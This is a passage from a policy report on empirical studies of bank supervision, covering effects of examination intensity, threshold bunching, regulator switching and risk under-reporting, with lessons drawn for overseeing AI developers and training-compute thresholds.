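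The FDIC, the FSA and FINMA all reviewed their own work, and each had reasons to prefer some explanations to others. An agency that blames a shortage of staff or legal powers can use that finding to request a larger budget or new powers. The chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, Patrick McHenry, called the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank "self-serving" and saw it as a justification for regulations that Democrats already wanted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023). Internal reviewers have better access to staff and records, and they sometimes criticise their employer severely. Their findings are most credible when they go against the agency's interest, as when the FDIC conceded that its New York managers remained responsible for how they used scarce staff.

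The largest omission from post-mortems is the firms that nobody investigates. Many lightly supervised banks did well in 2023, but post-mortems leave out the savings to those banks and their supervisors, which makes light supervision look worse than it is. They also leave out the failures that examiners prevented, such as when a bank corrected its liquidity in time, which makes close supervision look less useful than it is.

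Investigators could reduce both errors by studying survivors alongside failures. In its work on disclosures, GAO compared the three banks that failed in 2023 with four survivors, picked at random from 11 large banks whose share prices had also fallen that spring. Investigators could use the same method to compare examiners' hours, vacant posts and unanswered warnings at the failed banks with those at banks that survived the same panic.

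## Does lighter supervision make firms riskier? Statistical studies of banks

Because supervisors watch the riskiest banks most closely, a simple comparison can make supervision look useless or even harmful. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, found this problem in Federal Reserve records of supervisors' hours. A plain regression showed almost no link between the hours spent on a bank and its later troubles. When they corrected for supervisors' focus on troubled banks, the same records showed a large benefit from more supervision.

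To make this correction, economists look for banks that got more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their own risk, such as an office move, an old district boundary or an examination rota.

### An office move that removed the supervisors

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. In September 1983, the office responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Only two field supervisors remained to oversee almost 500 thrifts. Normal scrutiny did not return until early 1986, when other districts agreed to lend 250 staff for six weeks.

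Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts in the district that lost its supervisors with those in the rest of the country between the end of 1981 and mid-1985. The same federal rules applied to both groups. Congress had recently allowed thrifts to make riskier property investments, such as loans to developers. The share of assets in these investments rose by about 3.5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, and by the end of 1985 the gap exceeded 7 points. The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, but only because they counted more items such as goodwill as capital. Without those items, the ratio fell by about one percentage point, when the average thrift's official capital was only about 3.5 per cent of its assets. The shift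 into riskier property stopped when the borrowed supervisors arrived.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk caused about 24 more failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is rougher than the one for lending. It combines the increase in each kind of risk with how strongly that risk was linked to failure in other districts. It also appears to cover all of the district's thrifts, although the main comparison leaves out state-chartered ones. In the version published in 2021, they also find that each failure cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

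The main threat to these findings is that something else, most obviously the fall in oil prices, may have increased risk-taking in those five states. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, a conference discussion of the paper, Manela (2018) listed the general danger that a bad economy could raise risk and reduce supervision at the same time. To test the oil explanation, Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, since neither state produced much oil, and again found more risk-taking in Arkansas. Commercial banks, which answered to other agencies, showed no such change in the same five states. Oil is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result still comes from one event in one district.

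It was also an extreme event, because supervision almost disappeared at firms whose owners had little of their own money at stake and whose depositors had government insurance. An authority that only examines firms less often should expect a smaller effect.

### Similar banks with different amounts of attention

The Federal Reserve's twelve districts still have the boundaries that officials drew in 1913, so banks of the same size can rank very differently within their districts. At the end of 2014, the largest bank holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that each Reserve Bank spends more than twice as many hours supervising roughly the top five banks in its district as their size, complexity and ratings would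 predict.

Hirtle and colleagues matched these top-ranked banks with similar but lower-ranked banks in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. The largest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets, and the study left out the smaller half of holding companies, so the results apply to fairly large banks but not to small ones or the very largest. The top-ranked banks had a share of troubled loans about a quarter lower and earnings about 40 per cent less volatile, with the widest gaps in recessions. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. By one estimate, 20 per cent more supervisory hours make a bank safer by about as much as raising its capital ratio by 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

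However, a bank may be safer because it is the biggest in its area, regardless of how it is supervised. Loyal depositors or weak competition could give it steady profits without much risk. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks on their share of local deposits and, in a further check, on how highly investors valued them, but they still can't rule this explanation out. Too few banks failed for them to study failures, so they measured signs of risk instead.

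Eisenbach and colleagues used the same ranking along with two other sources of variation in supervisory hours. One is the examination schedule. Small, healthy banks get a full examination every two years rather than every year, so the hours spent on them vary from year to year. The other is trouble at other banks in a district, which draws supervisors away. All three sources gave similar results. Doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank lowers its chance of severe stress the next year (failure or one of the two worst ratings) by 2.3 percentage points from an average of 5.3 percent. The benefit is close to zero at the best-rated banks and about 8 percentage points at those rated 3 or worse.

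The estimated reduction in the chance of outright failure is about 1 percentage point, which is more than the average chance of failure, 0.5 per cent. A probability can't fall below zero, so this estimate can only describe the effect of small changes in hours.

### Moving supervisors between banks

Eisenbach and colleagues also modelled how supervisors divide their time, to simulate other ways of dividing it. In the model, a bank that is 10 per cent larger needs only about 6 per cent more hours to be equally safe. Actual hours rise in proportion to size because supervisors care more about large banks.

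After 2008 the Fed shifted supervisory hours towards large banks. For banks of a given size and risk, hours fell by about 20 per cent at those with under $10 billion in assets and rose by about 90 per cent at larger ones. In the simulation, this shift increased risk at small banks by more than it reduced risk at large ones, and the average bank became riskier. An earlier post by the same researchers on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), reports that when distress strains supervisors' resources, they take the hours they need from small banks and give large banks the same attention as before.

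The Fed's choice may still be right, because a large bank's failure does more damage, and the allocation formula sends supervisors where they prevent the most harm rather than the most failures. Eisenbach and colleagues do not estimate the wider damage from a failure and decline to say which allocation is best. But their results show that closer supervision of the top tier has a downside for the tiers below if the authority's total staff stays the same.

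They also find a case for more staff. If the Fed had had its 2014 staffing in 2007, bank distress would have been about 10 per cent lower from 2007 to 2013. Raising the budgets of the Fed and the two other federal bank supervisors by 1 per cent would cost about $47 million a year and save about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. The $270 million figure is uncertain because it applies the average reduction in failure risk to all $19 trillion of assets under the Fed's supervision. Most banks are small, but a few very large banks hold most of the assets, and extra hours of supervision may affect them quite differently.

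### Where inspectors look

Studies of on-site inspections in Europe come closer to measuring what supervision achieves than supervisory hours do, since hours measure only how much attention a bank gets. Each year the Bank of Italy identifies about 143 mutual banks (small local lenders) as candidates for inspection. A computer ranks them, and teams of about five people visit roughly 77 without warning. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) compared the visited banks with the other candidates between 2010 and 2017.

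In the quarter after an inspection, a bank's recorded bad loans rose by about 3.6 per cent, which suggests that banks had been hiding losses. Total lending fell by about 2.3 per cent and recovered within seven quarters. Banks cut lending to struggling borrowers and lent more to healthy firms. Inspected banks also replaced more of their directors and hired more staff for internal control.

The comparison depends on the ranking being unrelated to risk, and the Bank of Italy keeps the ranking formula secret. Supervisors also add about seven banks a year by hand, sometimes after a tip-off. Passalacqua and colleagues found no significant differences between inspected and uninspected candidates before the inspections, and they got similar results when they compared only banks that were inspected at different times. Hidden selection is still possible, but only on factors that did not show in the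 banks' accounts before the inspection.

During Portugal's financial rescue, supervisors and outside auditors inspected the country's eight largest banking groups. In *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues studied how the inspections affected lending to "zombie" firms, mainly ones whose debts exceeded their assets. Banks may keep lending to such firms to avoid admitting a loss. After an inspection, a bank was about 4 percentage points less likely to refinance a zombie, a fall of about 20 per cent.

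Supervisors chose these groups for their size, not at random. Bonfim and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing loans to the same firm from inspected and uninspected banks. But large banks may have reacted to the crisis differently from smaller ones, and the inspections were unusually intrusive.

The 2012 inspections covered only construction, real estate and closely linked businesses. Banks cut zombie lending there but not in other sectors, so the inspections did not make them more careful in general. Inspectors had forced banks to recognise losses in the inspected sectors, which removed the reason to keep lending to those borrowers.

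Supervisors can sometimes get a similar result without a visit. Brazil's central bank uses software to find inconsistencies in banks' reports and then follows them up. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik find in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* that banks respond by correcting the risks they report and lending less to weak borrowers.

### Why stricter supervision can raise the failure rate

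Better supervision does not always mean fewer failures. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of US bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. Federal and state examiners take turns at some state-chartered banks, and federal examiners tend to give worse ratings to banks in the same condition. The rotation therefore gave some banks a stricter examiner early in the 2008 crisis. The difference persisted because overstretched supervisors then concentrated on the banks they had already marked as troubled.

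Banks with stricter supervision admitted more losses and paid smaller dividends. They were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, when the average failure rate was 3.4 per cent. Supervisors closed the failing ones about a year sooner, and the deposit insurance fund lost less. The rota of federal and state examiners makes the comparison fairly convincing, but the two groups may differ in skill or resources as well as strictness.

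These results are consistent with those from the 1983 office move. Supervision before a crisis can stop a bank from taking risks that would later ruin it. Once a bank has losses, a strict supervisor exposes them and closes the bank, while a lenient supervisor would keep it open. So a count of failures over a few years could make the lenient supervisor look better.

Correia and colleagues also find that supervisors' ratings predict most failures within a year. Some of this accuracy comes from supervisors deciding when to close a bank, so a bad rating partly predicts their own decision. In a revised version, Correia and colleagues add that closures depend on a bank's reported capital, which supervisors help determine when they make the bank recognise losses. Silicon Valley Bank's failure was unusual because a run forced the closure.

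### Banks released from stricter rules in 2018

The studies so far mostly hold the rules constant and vary the supervision. The 2018 banking law changed both for large US banks. Between 2015 and early 2020, the large holding companies given relief by the law became riskier relative to other holding companies and contributed more to risk in the wider system. Their profitability and market value also rose, and their compliance costs fell. The *Risk.net* article *Fed ‘tailoring’ led to larger, less capitalised regional US banks* found a similar pattern, with several of the banks given relief growing while their capital ratios slipped, though its figures do not isolate the effect of the law.

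This evidence is weaker than evidence from a rota or an office move. The law applied to banks based on their size, and large banks may have responded differently to tax cuts or interest rates in the same years. Banks could also see the change coming and adjust early. Because rules and supervision loosened together, the comparison can't separate their effects. The period ends before the pandemic and the rise in interest rates that brought down Silicon Valley Bank, so the evidence shows that banks took more risk but doesn't show the losses that eventually resulted.

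### What closer supervision costs

Small banks bear a heavier compliance burden for their size. In a survey of US community banks that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysed in 2016, compliance took almost 9 per cent of non-interest expenses at banks with under $100 million in assets, but only about 3 per cent at those with $1 billion to $10 billion. Bankers supplied these figures themselves and had a reason to overstate the burden. The survey also combines the cost of following rules with the cost of hosting examiners, so it can't show how much fewer examinations alone would save a bank.

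The cost of supervision seems to be smaller. Eisenbach and colleagues find that more supervisory hours make unusually high operating expenses more likely, consistent with higher compliance costs, but make very poor overall returns less likely. Hirtle and colleagues cite work by Rezende and Wu, who found that more frequent mandatory examinations are associated with higher profits and lower loan losses. Examiners may catch bad lending early or help owners keep managers in check.

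Governments and banks also pay for the inspections. Rezende and Wu (2014), in *Effects of Banking Supervision*, put federal bank supervision at more than 10,000 people and $2 billion. The Portuguese inspections may have cost around €10 million, about 0.01 per cent of the €92 billion of loans they covered, but they took 347 people 153,000 hours.

The effect of stricter supervision on borrowers depends on timing. In the 2008 crisis, it reduced every category of lending, including business loans that had relatively few defaults, and banks cut jobs and branches. Correia and colleagues conclude that some temporary leniency can be worthwhile in a crisis. In calmer conditions, stricter supervision can increase lending. Granja and Leuz found that when the US government abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen AIG, its stricter successors led thrifts to lend more to small businesses.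 In the Italian study, employment in the provinces most exposed to inspections fell at first, as weak firms closed, and rose after two years.

Heavy fixed costs might also keep new banks out of the market, which would weaken competition. The number of new US banks fell from over 100 a year before the 2008 crisis to almost none. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, two Federal Reserve economists, estimated that at least three-quarters of this fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. Regulation could still account for the rest, and losing those banks would hurt customers.

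The case for proportionality is therefore strongest for simplifying rules and paperwork at very small banks. It is weaker for leaving small banks unexamined, since the Italian inspections found hidden losses at small local lenders. It is weaker still for lighter supervision of banks with tens of billions in assets, which can spread the fixed costs over much more business.

### What carries over to AI

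These studies measure the effect of increasing or reducing a mature form of supervision. Bank examiners have standard methods, a common rating scale and the power to close a bank. An AI authority that doubled its staff would not necessarily get the benefit that Eisenbach and colleagues found, because nobody has yet measured how much risk an hour of AI oversight removes. Oversight may also disrupt AI developers more than banks. An examination rarely stops a bank from lending the next day, but a long test before release could delay a developer's main product.

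The 1983 case is still a warning for laws that rely on written duties. The thrifts were under the same rules as their competitors elsewhere but took more risk when nobody checked on them. California's law creates no examiners to check that large developers follow their safety frameworks. AI developers don't have insured deposits, so their incentives differ from the thrifts', but they also would not bear all the harm from a catastrophe.

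The Portuguese results suggest that oversight may improve only what inspectors examine. If an authority tests whether models will help with biological weapons, developers may get better at preventing that without becoming more careful about cyberattacks.

AI also lacks an equivalent of the bad loan, a small and frequent loss that shows whether a firm is managing its risks. Incident reports could partly serve this purpose, but the developers being supervised write them. Closer oversight might also increase the number of reports at first, just as Italian inspections increased recorded bad loans, and an authority could mistake better reporting for worse safety.

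Authorities could learn more by planning comparisons from the start. National regulators under the EU's AI Act will oversee many providers of high-risk systems, and could choose by lottery which of a group of similar providers to inspect first. Such a comparison would be much harder for frontier developers. Suppose an authority inspects 30 of the 60 middle-tier developers in the earlier example, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure every year. Over five years, it should expect about three failures among the uninspected firms. If inspections halve the risk, it should expect one or two among the inspected firms, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. The authority would have to compare something more common, such as the flaws that independent testers find in each developer's models, and would still need evidence that those flaws predict serious failures.

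## Do firms change their size, regulator or reported risk to get lighter treatment?

Most banks have some say in how closely examiners watch them, so economists who measure the effects of supervision look for banks that had none. A bank can keep its assets below a threshold, change its legal status to get a different supervisor or, where the rules let it use its own estimates, report less risk than it takes. Staying small and changing supervisors are legal, but deliberately understating risk deceives the authority.

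### Banks that stop just below a threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed new duties on banks at two asset thresholds. At $10 billion, a bank had to run yearly stress tests, set up a risk committee with independent directors, report to a new consumer protection agency and accept a cap on the fees it charged shops for debit card payments. At $50 billion, it also faced the enhanced standards that Silicon Valley Bank was approaching in 2017.

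To see whether banks avoid crossing such thresholds, economists compare the number of banks near a threshold with the number they would expect without it. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that five regional US banks were within $50 billion of the $250 billion threshold in early 2025, and that another six were just below $100 billion. These banks may be avoiding the thresholds or may happen to be that size, so a raw count isn't enough to show avoidance.

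The expected number of banks at a given size comes from the overall pattern, in which the number of banks normally falls smoothly as size increases. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, looked for breaks in this pattern among US banks with at least $1 billion in assets. Before the financial crisis, there were 109 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion for every 100 with $9 billion to $10 billion. After Dodd-Frank, the figure was 42. Banks did not cluster below $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers can't explain the change.

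The amount of bunching also indicates what it costs a bank to cross the line. A bank that stays smaller than it would like gives up profit, and it gives up more the further it has to shrink. For a bank of a certain size, the lost profit exactly equals the cost of complying. If this bank would have had assets of A without the rule, and the threshold is T, the cost as a share of its profit is

τ = 1 − (T/A)·(1 + ln(A/T))

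Alvero and colleagues estimate A at about $10.97 billion for the $10 billion threshold, which implies that crossing it costs a bank 0.4 per cent of yearly profit. Crossing $50 billion costs a further 0.1 per cent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two costs total about $4.2 million a year, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers.

A bank will give up 9 per cent of its assets to save 0.4 per cent of its profit because the last loans it makes earn barely more than they cost to fund, so it loses little by not making them. Heavy bunching just below a threshold is therefore poor evidence that a rule is expensive.

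Surveys put the cost of Dodd-Frank much higher, at 9.9 per cent of profits in one by *Bank Director* magazine and 1.8 per cent in one by the American Action Forum, a think tank, but banks that answer surveys have a reason to exaggerate. Comparing the administrative expenses of banks above and below $10 billion puts the cost at almost nothing. But this comparison leaves out costs that never appear as expenses, such as having to hold more capital, and some banks have already avoided the cost by staying small.

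After the 2018 banking law relaxed the rules, the estimated cost of crossing the size threshold fell by about half at $10 billion, where the cap on debit card fees remained, and almost disappeared at $50 billion. The estimates for the period after the law use only six quarters of data.

### Waiting, then jumping

Most banks near $10 billion seem only to have delayed crossing that threshold, whereas the formula treats each bank as choosing a permanent size. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that after Dodd-Frank banks slowed their growth as they approached the threshold, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits. The banks then crossed it quickly, mainly by buying other banks. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

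A bank that grows from $9.5 billion to $13 billion in one purchase skips the range just above the threshold. Some of the gap that Alvero and colleagues found there probably comes from such jumps, so their estimate of the cost is less exact than the formula suggests.

While banks held back to stay below the threshold, their investments also grew more slowly and they earned a lower return on assets. When they did cross it, they bought larger and riskier banks. In the policy brief *Bright Lines*, Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew add that banks approaching the threshold paid more for their purchases than similar banks had before Dodd-Frank. The threshold may therefore encourage a bank to buy a large, risky competitor just as it changes tier, when its new supervisors may not be ready, as at Silicon Valley Bank.

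These findings are less certain than the bunching counts. When Ballew and colleagues allowed for fixed differences between individual banks, the estimated effects stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant.

Borrowers seem to have suffered little. Ballew and colleagues found no change in small-business lending or loan rates at the banks that slowed their growth. But they note that Bouwman, Hu and Johnson found that banks with $7 billion to $10 billion in assets increased their lending more slowly than smaller banks and charged higher rates on large corporate loans. Alvero and colleagues estimate that Dodd-Frank reduced the output of firms that depend on bank loans by about 0.02 per cent.

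Some banks reach a threshold without changing strategy, because a threshold fixed in dollars gets stricter as prices rise. Marsh and Jacobs, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, find that mergers drove most of the growth of individual banks before the pandemic, but that inflation has mattered more since.

Critics of asset thresholds often point to distortions like these. The International Center for Law & Economics' *How Arbitrary Thresholds Distort Financial Markets* (2026) accepts that thresholds can work when regulators base them on measurable risks, but objects to using size as a proxy for harm without enough evidence. Bunching shows that banks dislike the duties above a threshold, but they would dislike those duties even if the threshold were well placed, so bunching doesn't settle whether size is a good proxy for harm.

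Regulators will probably have far too few AI models near any one threshold to test for bunching. If ten models had training runs close to a threshold of 10^26 operations, seven or more would fall below it by chance about one time in six.

### The same bank under two sets of examiners

A US bank also has some choice of supervisor. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency. A bank with a state charter answers to its state and to a federal supervisor, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank joins the Federal Reserve System and the FDIC if it doesn't. A bank can use this choice to get lighter treatment only if some supervisors are more lenient than others. Comparing the ratings they give can't show this, because a supervisor that gives better ratings may have healthier banks.

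*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) solved this problem by studying banks that state and federal examiners take turns examining. These are healthy banks, mostly small ones, and the examiners switch every 12 or 18 months, so on average a bank should be in the same condition under both. Correia and colleagues later used the same rotation to study the 2008 crisis.

Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades at these banks, and 69 per cent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse on the five-point scale. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating therefore got worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, which depend most on the examiner's judgement.

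Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios after a federal examination, though the changes were small. Reported bad loans and profits began to change in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived, which suggests that some banks were preparing for a stricter examination.

State examiners were most lenient relative to federal examiners where unemployment was high. Agarwal and colleagues think state examiners were reluctant to be hard on local banks when jobs were scarce. Examiners were also more lenient in states that spent less on training them. Hopes of a job in banking do not seem to explain the leniency, because examiners in the lenient states were less likely to move into finance.

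The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), rejected these conclusions in a letter about an earlier draft. It argued that state and federal examiners share their findings, so neither rates a bank alone. But sharing should make the ratings more alike, so it can't explain why they differed. CSBS also objected that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate, which is harder to answer.

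Agarwal and colleagues reply that banks were later more likely to become "problem banks" if federal examiners had been unusually harsh on them compared with state examiners. However, a problem bank is one that examiners have rated 4 or 5, so strict federal examiners could have produced part of this result themselves. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. Failures are a better measure than ratings, but a weak local economy could have caused both the failures and the leniency.

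### Banks that change supervisor

The rotation shows how much supervisors differ, but not whether banks switch regulators to take advantage of the difference, because banks can't choose whose turn it is. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) counted 2,298 changes of main federal regulator between 1977 and 2003, involving about 11 per cent of banks. A third of the changes followed a merger. Rosen left these out of the main analysis because merging banks with different regulators have to pick one, and because the cost of combining them distorts their results for years.

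For the rest, Rosen compared banks' returns and risk before and after the switch. Banks that moved to escape limits on dangerous lending should have become more likely to fail without earning more, while those that moved to a regulator better suited to their business should have earned more with no added risk of failure. On average, returns stayed the same or rose after a switch, and the risk of failure did not increase. The improvement in returns came from switches after 1991.

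A bank may switch regulators for the benign reason that its business has changed. Chase Manhattan switched the regulator of its Delaware bank in 1990 so that the bank could sell insurance, and HSBC's US bank changed its charter in 2004 to expand more easily across the country. Rosen (2003) concluded in *Is Three a Crowd?* that regulators seem to specialise, and that banks with a new strategy could improve their performance by switching. One regulator may also allow a sensible new product that another considers too risky.

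Supervisors that charge fees lose income when a bank leaves, which gives them an incentive to be lenient with their largest banks. New York's banking department lost 27 per cent of its revenue when JPMorgan Chase moved to a national charter in 2004. Rosen found no sign in the results that regulators competed through leniency, but banks tended to hold less equity for their size after switching regulators. Few banks failed between the early 1990s and 2003, so a bank that had taken on more risk could still have looked safe when the study ended.

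In a more troubling case, Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, after the Comptroller's office had begun to scrutinise its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve had criticised one of its riskier kinds of mortgage. Agarwal and colleagues take this account from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. They found that more new state-chartered banks opened in states with relatively lenient examiners, although fast-growing states might attract new banks for other reasons.

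A regulator can refuse a bank that wants to switch to it. The Mercatus Center's *Consolidating Bank Supervisors* says the rules restrict switching by poorly performing banks while they are under orders to correct their problems, but leave other banks free to move. A bank that expects criticism from its regulator can still leave before the regulator issues it.

### Estimates that turn out too low

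Basel II uses estimates from banks' own models, including the chance that a borrower will default within a year. Under its standard formula, a bank needs about $9.2 million of capital for a typical $100 million corporate loan if that chance is 2 per cent, and about $7.4 million if it is 1 per cent.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that German banks' default estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the default rates that followed. Forecasts often miss, especially around a financial crisis, so this alone doesn't show that banks were misreporting. But *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a closely related study of the same reform, found no such error for loans that remained under the traditional approach, where the bank's estimate did not determine its capital requirement.

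The interest rates also suggest that banks understated risk deliberately. An earlier version of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* found that banks charged more for loans made under the new approach, as if they knew these loans were riskier than they reported. If they had honestly misjudged the risk, they should have set the interest rates too low as well. An honest mistake also would not explain why banks understated risk most where they had the most to gain.

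The reform mainly helped large banks, although regulators had meant it to match capital more closely to risk. Under the most elaborate rules, large banks' capital requirements fell, and they increased their lending at the expense of smaller banks, which had not adopted the models and were under simple rules.

### Several banks rating the same borrower

Comparing banks' estimates with actual defaults takes years and needs many defaults. Syndicated loans allow a quicker test, because several banks lend to one company under a single agreement and each makes its own estimate of how likely the company is to default. Since the borrower is the same, differences between the estimates must come from the banks.

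Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrowers. These banks benefit most from low estimates because they are closest to their minimum capital requirement. Plosser and Santos still found this pattern after allowing for permanent differences between banks, such as some always being more optimistic. The link with capital was strongest for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge.

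In an earlier draft, Plosser and Santos put the difference in estimated default risk at up to one percentage point across a bank's portfolio. This could increase the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by up to a third, for example from 9 to 12 per cent, without the bank raising new capital. Slides on the research, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, show a somewhat smaller effect. They report that risk-weighted assets fall by up to 20 per cent, which would increase the ratio by up to a quarter.

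Banks can disagree about a loan's risk without being dishonest. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, compared the ratings that nine large US banks gave to loans they shared. The estimates varied widely, but only a few banks consistently estimated a higher or lower chance of default than the others. Differences of opinion would produce that kind of scatter, but would not by themselves make a bank's estimates lower when it is short of capital.

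Plosser and Santos found that the risk estimates of banks with little capital explained loan interest rates less well than the estimates of better-capitalised banks did. This suggests that the weaker banks used information that was not in those estimates to set prices. It could also mean that their models were worse, so the finding is evidence that they misreported risk deliberately, but not proof.

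Comparing banks' risk estimates for the same loans can't show which bank is right, since all the lenders may be too optimistic. Shared loans are also mostly to large companies, so the results may not apply to mortgages or small businesses. The German study partly addresses the first problem by checking estimates against actual defaults.

### A shared test for AI models

The AI equivalent of a shared loan would be a single model rated by several parties, such as its developer, a government testing institute and independent researchers. They would all need the same version of the model and the same access to it, and they would need to answer the same question, for example how likely an untrained person is to complete a particular dangerous task with the model's help.

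One low risk rating from a developer would prove little, because the developer knows the model best and may be right. A pattern across many models would be more informative, such as a developer agreeing with outside testers about models clearly above or below a threshold but rating models close to it as much safer. The developer's better knowledge should not lower its ratings only where they affect the tier. Plosser and Santos used the same reasoning when they compared banks with more and less need for capital.

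Ratings of AI models would be harder to check than banks' ratings of borrowers. Banks all predict the same event, a default within a year, and enough borrowers default to show which banks were too optimistic. Serious AI accidents are much rarer. Raters could instead predict something that testers can soon measure, such as how many of 100 expert attempts will get past the model's safeguards, although a model that does well on this test could still be dangerous in other ways.

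### Real changes and false reports

The evidence is strongest that banks adjust their size to get lighter treatment. After Dodd-Frank, banks began to cluster only around the sizes where regulatory duties began, and the clustering shrank when Congress relaxed those duties. The evidence that banks understate their risk is nearly as strong. Studies in two countries used different methods, and both found that banks reported lower risk estimates where they had more to gain. The evidence that banks switch supervisors to get lenient treatment is the weakest. Supervisors do differ in strictness, but a change in the bank's business explains the results of switching at least as well.

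Staying below a size threshold is the best-documented behaviour, but under-reporting risk is probably more harmful. A bank that stays at $9.9 billion is smaller than it would have been, so its tier still matches its size. If a bank instead reports a 1 per cent chance of default when it expects 2 per cent, it keeps all of the risk but holds less capital against it, and its supervisor loses the information that would have shown the problem.

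A bank could also shrink briefly to get lighter treatment while reporting its size truthfully. The cap on debit card fees depends on a bank's assets at the end of the calendar year, so a bank could sell assets in December and buy them back in January. The stress-test rule uses an average over four quarters, which makes this much harder. The average also delays the response to real growth, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank.

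The same distinction applies to training compute. A developer can legally train a smaller model to stay below California's threshold. If it instead trains the larger model and leaves out the compute used for fine-tuning, its count is false and the model is just as capable.

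## Does training compute pick out the risky AI models?

An accurate count of training compute puts a model in the right tier only if compute is related to risk. Bank supervisors face the same problem with total assets, which outsiders can easily check but which did not reflect most of what was wrong at Silicon Valley Bank. Economists can compare bank size with a long record of failures, but serious AI failures are too rare for that, so researchers have mostly measured how closely compute follows capability. Risk also depends on safeguards, which a very capable model may have and a weaker one may lack.

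### The case for compute in 2024

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the standard case for using training compute to pick out risky models. A regulator can't examine every model closely, so it needs a simple filter to find the few that deserve more attention. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can measure it easily, knows it before training ends, and can't reduce it much without getting a weaker model.

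For a language model of the usual kind, the number of operations in the main training run is roughly

C ≈ 6·N·D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10^25, above the EU's line and below California's. A developer chooses N and D when it plans the run, so it can work out the tier in advance.

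An inspector can check a developer's reported training compute against its hardware. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Reaching 10^26 in that time takes about 29,000 such chips, which are hard to hide from an inspector who can see the developer's invoices.

Scaling laws link training compute to capability. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that each tenfold increase in compute, if used efficiently, lowered a model's error in predicting text by about 11 per cent. The pattern held over a very wide range of sizes, and models that predict text better also tend to be better at reasoning and coding. Compute is also expensive, so a high compute threshold mostly affects developers that can afford to comply.

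Heim and Koessler wanted crossing a compute threshold to lead to notification, then to tests and risk assessments. Those results, rather than compute, would inform the choice of safeguards. They also expected regulators to update the threshold and add other measures. The EU's act is fairly close to this design, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In California, crossing the threshold triggers the duties directly, and no later test can move a model to a higher or lower tier.

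Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticized compute thresholds the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker's main objection was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models were already beating much larger ones from a year or two before. Developers had achieved this with cleaner data, fine-tuning, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. They could also improve a finished model without adding to its training compute, by letting it use tools or spend longer on each answer.

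Hooker also saw little evidence for the thresholds governments had chosen. No publicly known model had yet crossed 10^26, so that threshold was a guess about where danger would begin. If governments insisted on using compute, Hooker preferred a threshold that moves with the current range of models, combined with an index of other risk measures.

By 2024, both sides agreed that any fixed compute threshold would go out of date and that compute needed to be used alongside other measures. They disagreed about whether a threshold would stay useful long enough to be worth writing into law. That depends on rates of change that researchers have since tried to measure.

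### How many models a fixed line will catch

Training runs keep getting larger, so more models exceed any fixed compute threshold every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many will do so, and cites estimates that by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations and two with more than 10^26.

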